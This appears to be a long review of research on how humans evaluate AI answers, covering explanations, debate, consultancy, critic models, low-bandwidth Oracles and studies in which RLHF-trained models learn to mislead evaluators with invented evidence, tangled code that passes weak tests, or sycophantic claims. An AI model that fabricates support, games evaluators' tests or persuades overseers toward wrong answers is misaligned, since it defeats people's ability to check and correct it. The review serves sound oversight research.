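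Participants did find explanations less credible when the reasons, even if true, wouldn't have supported the verdict. This fits with people noticing self-contradictions in ChatGPT's explanations. Readers can check an argument's logic from the text alone, but not whether its facts are true.

The experiment probably shows deceptive explanations at their best, because the researchers filtered GPT-3's output for quality. One of their printed trivia examples also has its labels reversed. The statement "The black box in a plane is black" is labeled true, and the explanation that the box is bright orange is labeled deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. The result for headlines doesn't depend on the trivia statements.

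### When people can open the evidence

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 participants to consider eight claims each, taken from professional fact-checking sites. For each claim, everyone saw a true-or-false verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, with the model's certainty as a percentage, and could open the two documents the verdict relied on. One group saw nothing else, another read an explanation of the verdict, and a third read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain.

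For each claim, participants had five minutes to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research. The researchers had selected equal numbers of right and wrong verdicts.

| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.05 |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.93 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.22 |

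None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The study was large enough to detect medium-sized effects but may have missed smaller ones, so the gap of seven percentage points between the two kinds of explanation could still be real. But the results show no sign of a large benefit from explanations, or of the large harm that the ChatGPT study seemed to show.

The most likely reason is that people read the documents. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, people clicked links to outside sources only 10–28% of the time. Explanations did reduce this reading. Without one, 83% of participants opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given one. Those two groups judged the claims about as well, so for some claims the explanation seems to have been an adequate summary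 of the evidence.

People who trusted the model more tended to use its explanations more and the documents less. If that trust is misplaced, the people most likely to accept a wrong answer are also the least likely to look at the evidence against it.

An explanation may matter little when evaluators can settle the question by reading the documents themselves. In a trial run, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true, with no time limit. People read the documents and often ignored the model's verdict and explanation. The researchers then added a time limit and changed the question to make participants pay more attention to the model.

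Documents also have weaknesses as evidence. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and participants tried to guess from the style which were reliable. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A model choosing the documents could favor those that looked respectable in this way.

Still, Leike and colleagues didn't say what an explanation should contain, and a source that the reader can open is a kind of support. So these experiments don't count against asking for support, but they suggest asking for the source as well as the model's account of what the source says.

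### Questioning an unreliable assistant

A reader can't ask a fixed explanation for clarification, but participants in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) could question the model as much as they liked. It was a 52-billion-parameter model from Anthropic that made frequent mistakes. Some participants used it to answer multiple-choice exam questions, many requiring specialist knowledge. Others answered questions about a story of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

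| | Exam questions | Story questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |

Accepting the model's answers more often can't explain this result. Someone who always copied the model would have answered about two-thirds of the questions correctly, so participants must have gotten something from the conversation that wasn't in the model's answer.

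Their notes describe several methods. For the stories, they asked the model to quote the passage containing the answer, then looked for the quotation in the text. Even when the model only paraphrased, it often mentioned a distinctive term, such as "radium gun", that they could search for.

For the exam questions, participants asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation each time, and looked for inconsistencies among the answers. Comparing short answers this way gives more information than taking each one separately, as with the planned yes/no questions that recover a satisfying assignment. Some participants also asked for definitions and facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them first.

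These methods left many errors undetected. Participants sometimes accepted plausible false claims because they knew too little about the subject and had no way to look it up. Bowman and colleagues combined the participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence. The combined answer reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 exam questions, but only 81% of those answers were right. On the stories, where people could check the model's claims against the text, 88% of the 89 answers at that confidence were right.

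The experiment was small, with five people working on each set of questions. The researchers left out one person from each group who had scored far higher than the others without help. The researchers argued that the experiment was meant for people who lacked the relevant knowledge or skill, but the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, and they came to trust the assistant on facts and distrust it on arithmetic and long chains of reasoning, a rule of thumb that wouldn't suit today's models.

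### When checking is worth the effort

People may choose not to check an answer even when they can. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice", in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking easier than doing the task alone.

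In the experiments, people used the explanations when the task was harder, and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI system's prediction. When the explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and accepted more wrong answers. People accepted fewer wrong answers when they were offered a bonus for doing the task properly. In a separate test, people gave up some of their pay for an AI system with more understandable explanations.

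The pay per answer in Bansal and colleagues' review task gave participants little incentive to check the system's answers. They earned 5 cents for each correct judgement and took about 17 seconds per review. The system was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so someone who checked everything perfectly would get eight more right than someone who accepted every answer, and would earn 40 cents more for about 14 minutes' work. The researchers anticipated this and offered an extra dollar for accuracy above 95%, which raised the reward for perfect checking to $1.40.

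If the system had been right about 49 of the 50, perfect checking would have earned 5 cents more than no checking, because someone who accepted every answer would already have qualified for the bonus. As models improve, each check is less likely to find an error, so evaluators have less reason to check, even though an error they miss may do just as much damage. A developer could restore some of the incentive by mixing in answers it knows are wrong and paying evaluators for each one they catch.

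Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in their 2023 paper *In Search of Verifiability* that explanations help only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. If an explanation gives the reader no way to verify the answer, paying the reader to study it longer won't help.

These two ideas explain much of the disagreement between the experiments. The people who read only ChatGPT's explanations had no source to compare them with, so extra effort could reveal contradictions but not false facts. The LSAT justifications gave people more to read, but people still had to compare the options themselves. In the accounts that Bansal and colleagues analysed, only about 5% of the people who had seen explanations mentioned using them to check the system's reasoning, and this was rarest on the LSAT questions.

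The story questions, by contrast, came with a text that participants could search for quotations, though five minutes was too short to read its 5,000 words carefully. Help from the model raised accuracy by 28 percentage points on these questions, compared with 18 on the exam questions, where participants had no text to search. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so ease of checking may not fully explain the larger gain.

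Even when participants saw both ChatGPT's explanation and the Wikipedia paragraphs, they agreed with 57% of its wrong verdicts. They had about 1,900 words to read for each claim, and the paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. ChatGPT was wrong more often on the rest, so participants were sometimes missing the same fact that it was.

The choices open to participants also affect the results. Si and colleagues made people say whether each claim was true or false, so anyone who doubted ChatGPT had to choose the opposite verdict. Warren and colleagues let participants ask for more research, so they could act on a doubt without deciding that the claim was wrong. This difference may explain part of the gap between the false positive rates of 65% and 39.5%. Leike's policy of withholding approval from answers that lack support is closer to Warren and colleagues' design.

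### Pointing to a place on the page

The most favourable result comes from a system that shows where it found its answer instead of arguing for it. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that answers questions about scanned pages. The model produces a heatmap of the areas relevant to the question and draws a red rectangle around the area where it locates the answer. It then crops the page to the rectangle and reads the answer from that part alone, so the rectangle faithfully shows where on the page the answer came from.

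The researchers tested the explanations on 17 volunteers, 11 of them students. In one part of the test, participants saw four right answers and two wrong ones, each with its explanation. They judged the right answers correct 88% of the time and the wrong ones correct 9% of the time. If the model were right 70% of the time and these rates held, about 96% of the answers people approved would be right.

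In another part of the study, the researchers hid the model's answer and asked participants to work it out from the rectangle and heatmap. Participants' accuracy was 0.88 when the model had been right and 0.15 when it had been wrong. These figures measure how often the explanation led people to the right answer, not how often they caught a wrong one. Participants seem to have noticed when the explanation didn't lead them to the right answer, because their average confidence fell from 6.4 to 3.35 on a seven-point scale.

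This is weak evidence. The false positive rate of 0.09 comes from 34 judgements, three of which were mistaken, and these covered only two wrong answers. The study also had no comparison group without explanations. Participants could see the whole page, and a typical question asked for the name of a university, so they might have caught the wrong answers without an explanation.

Even so, examples in the paper show why this kind of explanation can expose errors. Asked how much an organisation had spent on publications in 1987, the model drew its rectangle around the right figure but misread 10,596 as 10,646, which anyone looking at the rectangle can see. In another example, it gave a total bill of $1,000.00 and drew the rectangle around an area with no readable text. The model chooses where to point but can't change what is on the page, whereas a model that writes its own argument supplies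 both the claim and the facts meant to support it.

The restriction seems to reduce accuracy. On a standard test that scores how closely each answer matches the correct text, from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.43, and a similar model that could read the whole page scored 0.77. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the second model also processed each page in much finer detail.

The method suits questions whose answers appear in the document. A model asked whether a contract contains a penalty clause can support "yes" by drawing a rectangle around the clause, but it has nothing to point to if the answer is "no", as with the backdoor question.

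## Does it help to show the evaluator arguments for both answers?

An explanation for a wrong answer can leave out the evidence against it, and a reader who sees nothing else may not notice. Someone arguing for the other answer has a reason to point out that evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's proposal for debate relies on this, and on the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Their theorem assumes a judge who makes no mistakes, so we need experiments to find out whether debate helps human judges.

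Short answers suit debate because a yes/no question has only two answers to defend. Most of the experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy resembles the remedy that Leike and colleagues proposed, except that the adviser often tries to mislead. Debate could therefore do better than consultancy but no better than showing the judge no arguments.

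### Arguments for readers who have the text

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, used multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question they kept the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen experienced writers read the texts and wrote short arguments, each defending one of the two answers with up to three quotations. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer, and the bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong.

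The judges were 194 crowd workers, who had 90 seconds per question. In one condition they had only the story to look through, in another they also had the quotations for both answers, and in a third they had the story, the quotations and the arguments. Their accuracy was 63–70% with the story alone, 72–74% with the quotations added, and 68–72% with the quotations and arguments added. Accuracy is given as a range because it varied with the method the researchers had used to pick the wrong answers.

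So the quotations helped, but the arguments added nothing and may have done some harm. Lack of time probably wasn't the reason, because the judges who saw arguments typically finished in 57 seconds. Of the 91 judges who answered a follow-up survey, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them as too misleading. These 21 were just as accurate as the judges who used the arguments.

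The quotations could mislead too. Judges were more likely to choose an answer when more quotations were offered for it. When they saw no arguments, the increase was about three percentage points for each extra quotation.

The two writers had worked separately, so neither had answered the other's points. The researchers added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). One question asked about the main concern of an alien ship that had captured some people. The wrong answer was delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer arguing for this answer quoted the ship's remark that its "masters" would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and claimed that bounty hunters typically demand this. The writer of the rebuttal pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

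This time the researchers chose the 16 most accurate of 32 judges, gave them up to five minutes per judgement and let them decline to answer. They first set the scoring so that judges should answer if they were at least 60% sure, and later raised this to 75%. These were the results after the rebuttals:

| What judges saw besides the story | Sureness required | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
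| Quotations | 60% | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 60% | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Quotations | 75% | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 75% | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no significant difference under either rule. Requiring judges to be more confident before answering had a larger effect. Among judges who read the arguments, it raised the accuracy of the answers they gave from 78% to 83%, but they declined to answer three times as often.

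### Skilled debaters and a hidden text

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used questions from the same collection but didn't let the judges see the story. Their 19 participants, who took turns as debaters and judges, included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story per turn, and the software highlighted exact quotations so that the judge knew they were genuine. Judges could ask questions and extend the debate, though extending it slightly lowered their score.

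Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Both methods did much better than guessing, since judges almost always started out close to 50% sure of either answer. But consultants who defended a wrong answer still fooled the judge 40% of the time.

Debate had the advantage even though judges saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies, where the consultants quoted more per turn and sessions lasted longer. Who chose the quotations mattered more than how much judges saw. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can supply that evidence, and if the opponent has no reply to a claim, the judge has some reason to believe it.

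The debates could also have been better. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater hadn't made good use of important evidence. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before either debater could reply to the other.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time in debates and 80% in consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than the humans had and often repeated itself. It also argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges found the right answer 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong one, but only 74% of the time when it defended the right one.

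Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from a similar model, GPT-4-Turbo, by generating 16 drafts of each argument and using the one a second model rated most persuasive. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story exactly. Human judges who couldn't see the story were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. In earlier work, people with access to the whole text had scored 89% on a harder-to-mark version of the questions, so debate came close to replacing access to the text.

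These results were probably better than those of Parrish and colleagues because the judges had no access to the story except through the debate. A debater who quotes a decisive passage is much more useful to someone who can't look for it. Longer exchanges probably don't explain the improvement. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, letting human judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy, and extra rounds didn't help when GPT-4-Turbo was the judge.

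Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the advisers were, with language models as judges. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, because the consultants improved most at defending wrong answers. Debaters improved more at defending the right answer, and judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This is some of the best evidence for having an opponent, though the researchers varied persuasiveness by choosing among a model's drafts, not by training it to win.

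### How much of the benefit comes from quotations?

When Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, it was most accurate when it saw only the two sides' quotations, less accurate when it saw both arguments and quotations, and least accurate when it saw arguments without quotations. The arguments helped the side defending the wrong answer, as they may also have done with Parrish and colleagues' human judges. Neither Khan and colleagues nor Michael and colleagues tested human judges who saw only the quotations.

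This suggests that the judge gains mainly from evidence that the debaters can't make up. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the real story couldn't tell.

An opponent is still useful when the judge sees only quotations, because each side can include passages that the other left out. If a contract has a penalty clause on page 3 and an exception on page 40, someone arguing that the penalty applies can quote the clause accurately and omit the exception. The judge learns of the exception if the other side quotes it. But if no single passage settles the question, someone has to explain how the passages relate, and the judge must again assess an argument.

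Because people usually review an answer from one model, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes a way to limit the influence of arguments without adding an opponent. People decide whether to accept the answer based only on the checks it has passed, and each check has a limited chance of passing a false claim. This is difficult because the model's replies can affect which question comes next, so the limit has to hold however the conversation goes.

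### When the judge lacks skill instead of information

Hiding a story from the judge is a convenient way to give the adviser more knowledge, but people who evaluate AI systems can often see everything relevant and still not understand it. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) studied both situations in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using language models as judges. They turned nine sets of questions into choices between two answers. In some sets, only the advisers could read an article containing the answer. In others, such as mathematics and science questions, judges and advisers had the same information, but the advisers were more capable.

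Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task. Its advantage over letting the judge answer alone was less consistent. When the judge couldn't see the article, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though giving the judge the article helped more. On the text questions where everyone had the same information, the results depended on the judge:

| Judge, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters | Debate compared with answering alone |
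| --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. So debate brought, at most, a small gain where the judge lacked skill. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is wrong half the time.

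Real models usually try to give the right answer, so the researchers also looked at the sessions in which the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions without an article, that answer was right 84% of the time. In consultancies, judges were about equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen correctly or not, so an answer they approved was hardly more likely to be right than the adviser's accuracy alone would suggest.

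When an opponent argued against the adviser's choice, judges accepted wrong choices much less often, but also accepted right choices somewhat less often. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong choice does more damage than rejecting a right one. Adding an opponent didn't always raise overall accuracy, because most of the adviser's choices were right.

### Debates about disputed facts

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people who already had opinions about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks. Participants gave an initial answer, spent three rounds questioning either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and then answered again. The debaters and the consultant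 could cite reference sources.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The fall with consultancy was small because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Across all 448 consultancies, participants moved toward the consultant's answer whether it was right or wrong. In a debate, each answer has an advocate, so a judge who chooses the right answer 70% of the time sides with the advocate for the wrong one the other 30%.

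| | Sided with a right answer | Sided with a wrong answer | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before consultancy | 62% | 39% | 1.58 |
| After consultancy | 84% | 63% | 1.34 |
| Before debate | 63% | 37% | 1.72 |
| After debate | 70% | 30% | 2.34 |

Suppose these participants were approving answers from a model that is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, about 79% of the answers they approved before consultancy would be right, compared with 76% after consultancy and 85% after debate. The calculation assumes that the model's wrong answers are no harder to judge than other wrong answers. Kenton and colleagues suspect they are harder, because models tend to make mistakes on difficult questions.

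Consultancy reduced accuracy most among people with mainstream views, from 63% to 56%. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptics became more accurate with both methods, with no significant difference between the two.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a much stronger adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, and less familiar subjects. Each of 507 participants judged one question about one of ten scientific and technological developments. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. For example, someone who thinks supersonic passenger aircraft never existed is likely to assume that American policy on them in the 1970s was about exploratory research, when it actually restricted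 an existing market.

Reading a debate, in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which wasn't a significant change. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group and ended only nine points higher, so the contrast is less striking than it looks. Two other groups read debates and then discussed them, one with other people and the other with AI models. Reading the debates raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0% and from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither gain was significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. The discussions added almost nothing to accuracy.

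These two experiments suggest that debate can be better than no argument, at least for people who know little about a subject or have mistaken beliefs about it. They don't show that debate is better than other uses of the same time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, and participants might have done as well or better by reading the sources themselves. Even after debate, participants chose the wrong answer 30% of the time in one experiment and 42% in the other.

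Confident judgements were more often correct. Among Carro and colleagues' participants who read debates on their own or before a discussion with other people, 61% were right. Only 28% were at least 85% confident, and 75% of those were right. If a developer discarded the other judgements, as Leike's policy would require, a quarter of the remaining training labels would still be wrong.

AI judges benefited less consistently from the same debates. When Carro and colleagues gave them no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, but the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop wasn't quite statistically significant. So developers who replace human judges with cheaper models can't assume that results for people will carry over.

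### A single written criticism

A debate requires somebody to defend the wrong answer, even when everyone knows it is wrong. A critic only has to point out an answer's flaws, and can agree with the answer if it has none. Criticism also takes less time to read. OpenAI tested this idea in two projects that Leike co-authored.

In the first, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), evaluators looked for faults in summaries of stories and articles. Some also saw eight criticisms written by a model. Those who saw the criticisms found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for those who didn't. They may just have been accepting bad criticisms, so the researchers also asked people to write misleading summaries with a known flaw. Evaluators found that flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without it.

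The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. They judged about the same share valid whether evaluators had help (71%) or not (73%). But evaluators with help made more criticisms, so the number of valid ones per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic called CriticGPT on computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, and the critic learned from their ratings of its comments. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers did, although the reviewers typically had five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program.

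The critic also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints than the reviewers did. When reviewers started from its comments and removed the ones they disagreed with, they were about as thorough as the critic alone and made fewer false complaints, though still more than reviewers working without it. The researchers could make the critic more cautious, but then it missed more real bugs. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

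They also ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that a human evaluator had rated flawless, most of which weren't code. In 24% of the cases where the critic reported a problem, a second evaluator who read its criticism substantially lowered the rating. Without criticism, second evaluators gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critic probably found real mistakes that people had missed, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out. Some evaluators may also have believed a false complaint.

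A critic can quote parts of a summary or program to show what is wrong with it, but a critic who disagrees with a bare "yes" has to make the whole argument against it. This is one reason to ask for an explanation even when the evaluator can't judge it unaided. A critic can then point the evaluator to a single false step, as in the debate protocols, unless the argument is obfuscated.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how much of debate's benefit a single critique can provide. One model wrote a program or solved a visual logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, as in Kenton and colleagues' harder cases, and neither the solver nor the critic had to defend an answer it had not chosen.

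Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the first model defend its answer. In those three, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7–10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. The critic often gave the judge something definite to check, such as an input on which the program failed. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so one criticism provided most of the benefit while using fewer resources.

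In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers themselves far less often when they had a critic's opinion, and summarised that opinion instead. With only five pairings, the researchers can't separate these two causes from general differences in ability. People may also check less when given a critic's opinion, since Warren and colleagues' participants opened fewer documents when they had an explanation to read. A criticism that names a failing input helps an evaluator who runs the program on it, but an evaluator who just trusts the critic is still relying on an unchecked answer.

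## What happens to explanations when a model is trained to win approval?

Most of the explanations in these experiments came from models not trained to win their evaluators' approval. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does train models to win approval, so it rewards bad explanations when evaluators fail to notice that they are bad.

### Two ways to raise the approval rate

Suppose a model is right with probability p, and an evaluator approves right answers at a rate a and wrong answers at a rate b. The overall approval rate is

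pa + (1 − p)b.

The model can raise its approval rate by being right more often, which raises p, or by arguing better, which raises a and b. In the earlier example, the model is right 70% of the time and the evaluator approves 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so the approval rate is 81%. That rate rises to 84% if the model's accuracy rises to 80%, or if accuracy stays at 70% and the evaluator approves 70% of wrong answers.

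With a weaker evaluator, who approves 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, ten extra points of accuracy raise the approval rate by only half a point, while ten extra points on the false positive rate still raise it by three. So the worse the evaluator is at telling right answers from wrong ones, the less the model gains from being right. Whether training improves the model's accuracy or its arguments also depends on which is easier to learn. When a question is beyond the model's ability, arguing better may be the only way to raise the approval rate.

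An explanation also gives the model far more to vary than a bare "yes" does. If an explanation has twenty sentences and each can be worded in two ways, there are about a million versions that all support the same answer.

### Keeping answers short for safety

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes restricting an AI's answers rather than asking it to explain them. An Oracle is an AI system that can affect the world only by answering questions. The paper assumes a worst case in which the Oracle is extremely intelligent, wants to escape, and can produce at least one message that would lead its users to release it. A low-bandwidth Oracle may only choose from a list of answers that its users consider safe. In the extreme case the list is "yes" and "no", and neither word is likely to persuade users to release it. Users who want more general answers can estimate the length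 of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

But short answers can add up to a long one. Suppose users trust any 5-bit message, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs 10 bits. They might ask one Oracle for half the answer and a second Oracle for the rest. If they can't check either half until they have both, each Oracle could supply half of a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that people can split into parts and verify one part at a time. They also make each reward depend only on the current answer, so that an Oracle gains nothing by spreading a message over several answers.

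The Oracle still needs a reward for being right, and in the examples given, that reward depends on later events. The Oracle might name the company whose shares will do best over the next week, and the users wait a week to see if it was right. If they want to know which research project is most promising, they fund the Oracle's choice and a random one, then compare the two. Short answers are not much of a problem for questions like these, because the users eventually learn how good the answer was. When they never learn this, a low-bandwidth Oracle gives them only a "yes" with nothing to support it.

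Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual Oracle, allows long answers. The Oracle is rewarded only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system scores it against what happens later. Because persuading a reader earns no reward, this would remove the incentive to write misleading explanations. But it works only for questions that an automatic system can score, and training on those questions doesn't require explanations.

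Explanations involve a trade-off because the words that give an evaluator evidence can also be used to persuade. How serious this is depends on the kind of support. Naming 83 as a factor of 8051 takes 7 bits, and pointing to one word in a 5,000-word story takes 13. Either can settle a question while leaving the model almost no room to argue. A page of prose takes thousands of bits and may not settle anything. This is a reason to ask for the shortest support that would settle the question, such as a factor, an input that unlocks a program or a place in a document, though that doesn't help when only an argument can settle it.

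Keeping answers short also doesn't stop a model from telling people what they want to hear. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied AI shopping assistants whose customers wanted a product with a particular feature. In a third of the scenarios, the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature. In another third, it showed that the product lacked the feature, and in the rest it didn't show either way. The researchers compared Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, before and after training for customer satisfaction.

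| Assistant's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not stated | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant's information supported about 73% of its claims that a product had the feature. After training, it supported about 39%. Claiming the feature every time would have scored 33%. The model's answers to separate multiple-choice questions suggested that training had made its claims less truthful without making it more confused about the products. Each claim was a yes or no, and the customers couldn't check it when they rated the assistant.

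### Evaluators who did worse after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of whether training makes explanations more misleading. Its questions came from the same collection as those in the debate experiments. Each question was about a long passage and had one right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Meta's Llama-2-7B had to choose an answer and write an argument for it.

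During training, the researchers replaced the evaluators with a reward model, and they tried two versions. The task-specific one was trained on judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected from people evaluating arguments about such passages. The general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two models' replies.

Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, then judged answers the model had given before and after training, without knowing which were which. They could read the passage and had three minutes per question. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. The researchers also had ten students judge programs. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests on it.

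| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so a change in question difficulty can't explain the rise. Evaluators also approved more of the trained model's answers overall, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the answers were hardly more accurate.

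On the reading task, the model was right about half the time, so an evaluator with a 50% error rate would approve right and wrong answers equally often. At an error rate of 42.9%, the evaluator approves right answers more often by about 14 percentage points. At 58.5%, she approves wrong answers more often by about 17 points, and in Rad and colleagues' analysis, training on such approvals would make a model worse. With the general reward model, the difference in favour of right answers shrank from about 18 points to 4.

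At least seven in ten evaluators made more mistakes after the model was trained, whichever reward model the researchers had used. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, so laziness doesn't explain the increase. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws, such as defending one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their made-up evidence was more convincing. On a question about funding open-access journals, the trained model invented economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

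Si and colleagues' participants often caught ChatGPT's wrong explanations by their contradictions, and training for approval seems to remove that clue.

Something similar happened with the programs. The researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators tended to write only a few simple tests. The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled and harder to read, but often passed every test the evaluators tried. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

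The researchers also trained models with a reward for being correct rather than for seeming correct, and false positives rose much less. On the reading task, evaluators tended to find these models' arguments unconvincing and to mark themselves unsure, presumably because training had not rewarded the arguments.

### Could the model have learned to be right?

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll found serious problems in this work's code when they set out to build on it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), they report that the training program cut off each passage after fewer than 500 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer about 86–88% of the questions.

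The reward model scored each argument without access to the passage, using only the question, the two options and the model's response. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check whether it was correct, which left the model being trained able to do little except guess and argue well. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original code, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

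They then repeated the reading experiment with the general type of reward model. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%.

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the reasoning but took the full passages away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the passages account for most of the improvement. But even without the passages, reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which is the pattern they call reward hacking. That definition is narrower than an evaluator would want. It excludes a model whose accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments get more convincing, even though that model's explanations are becoming less useful.

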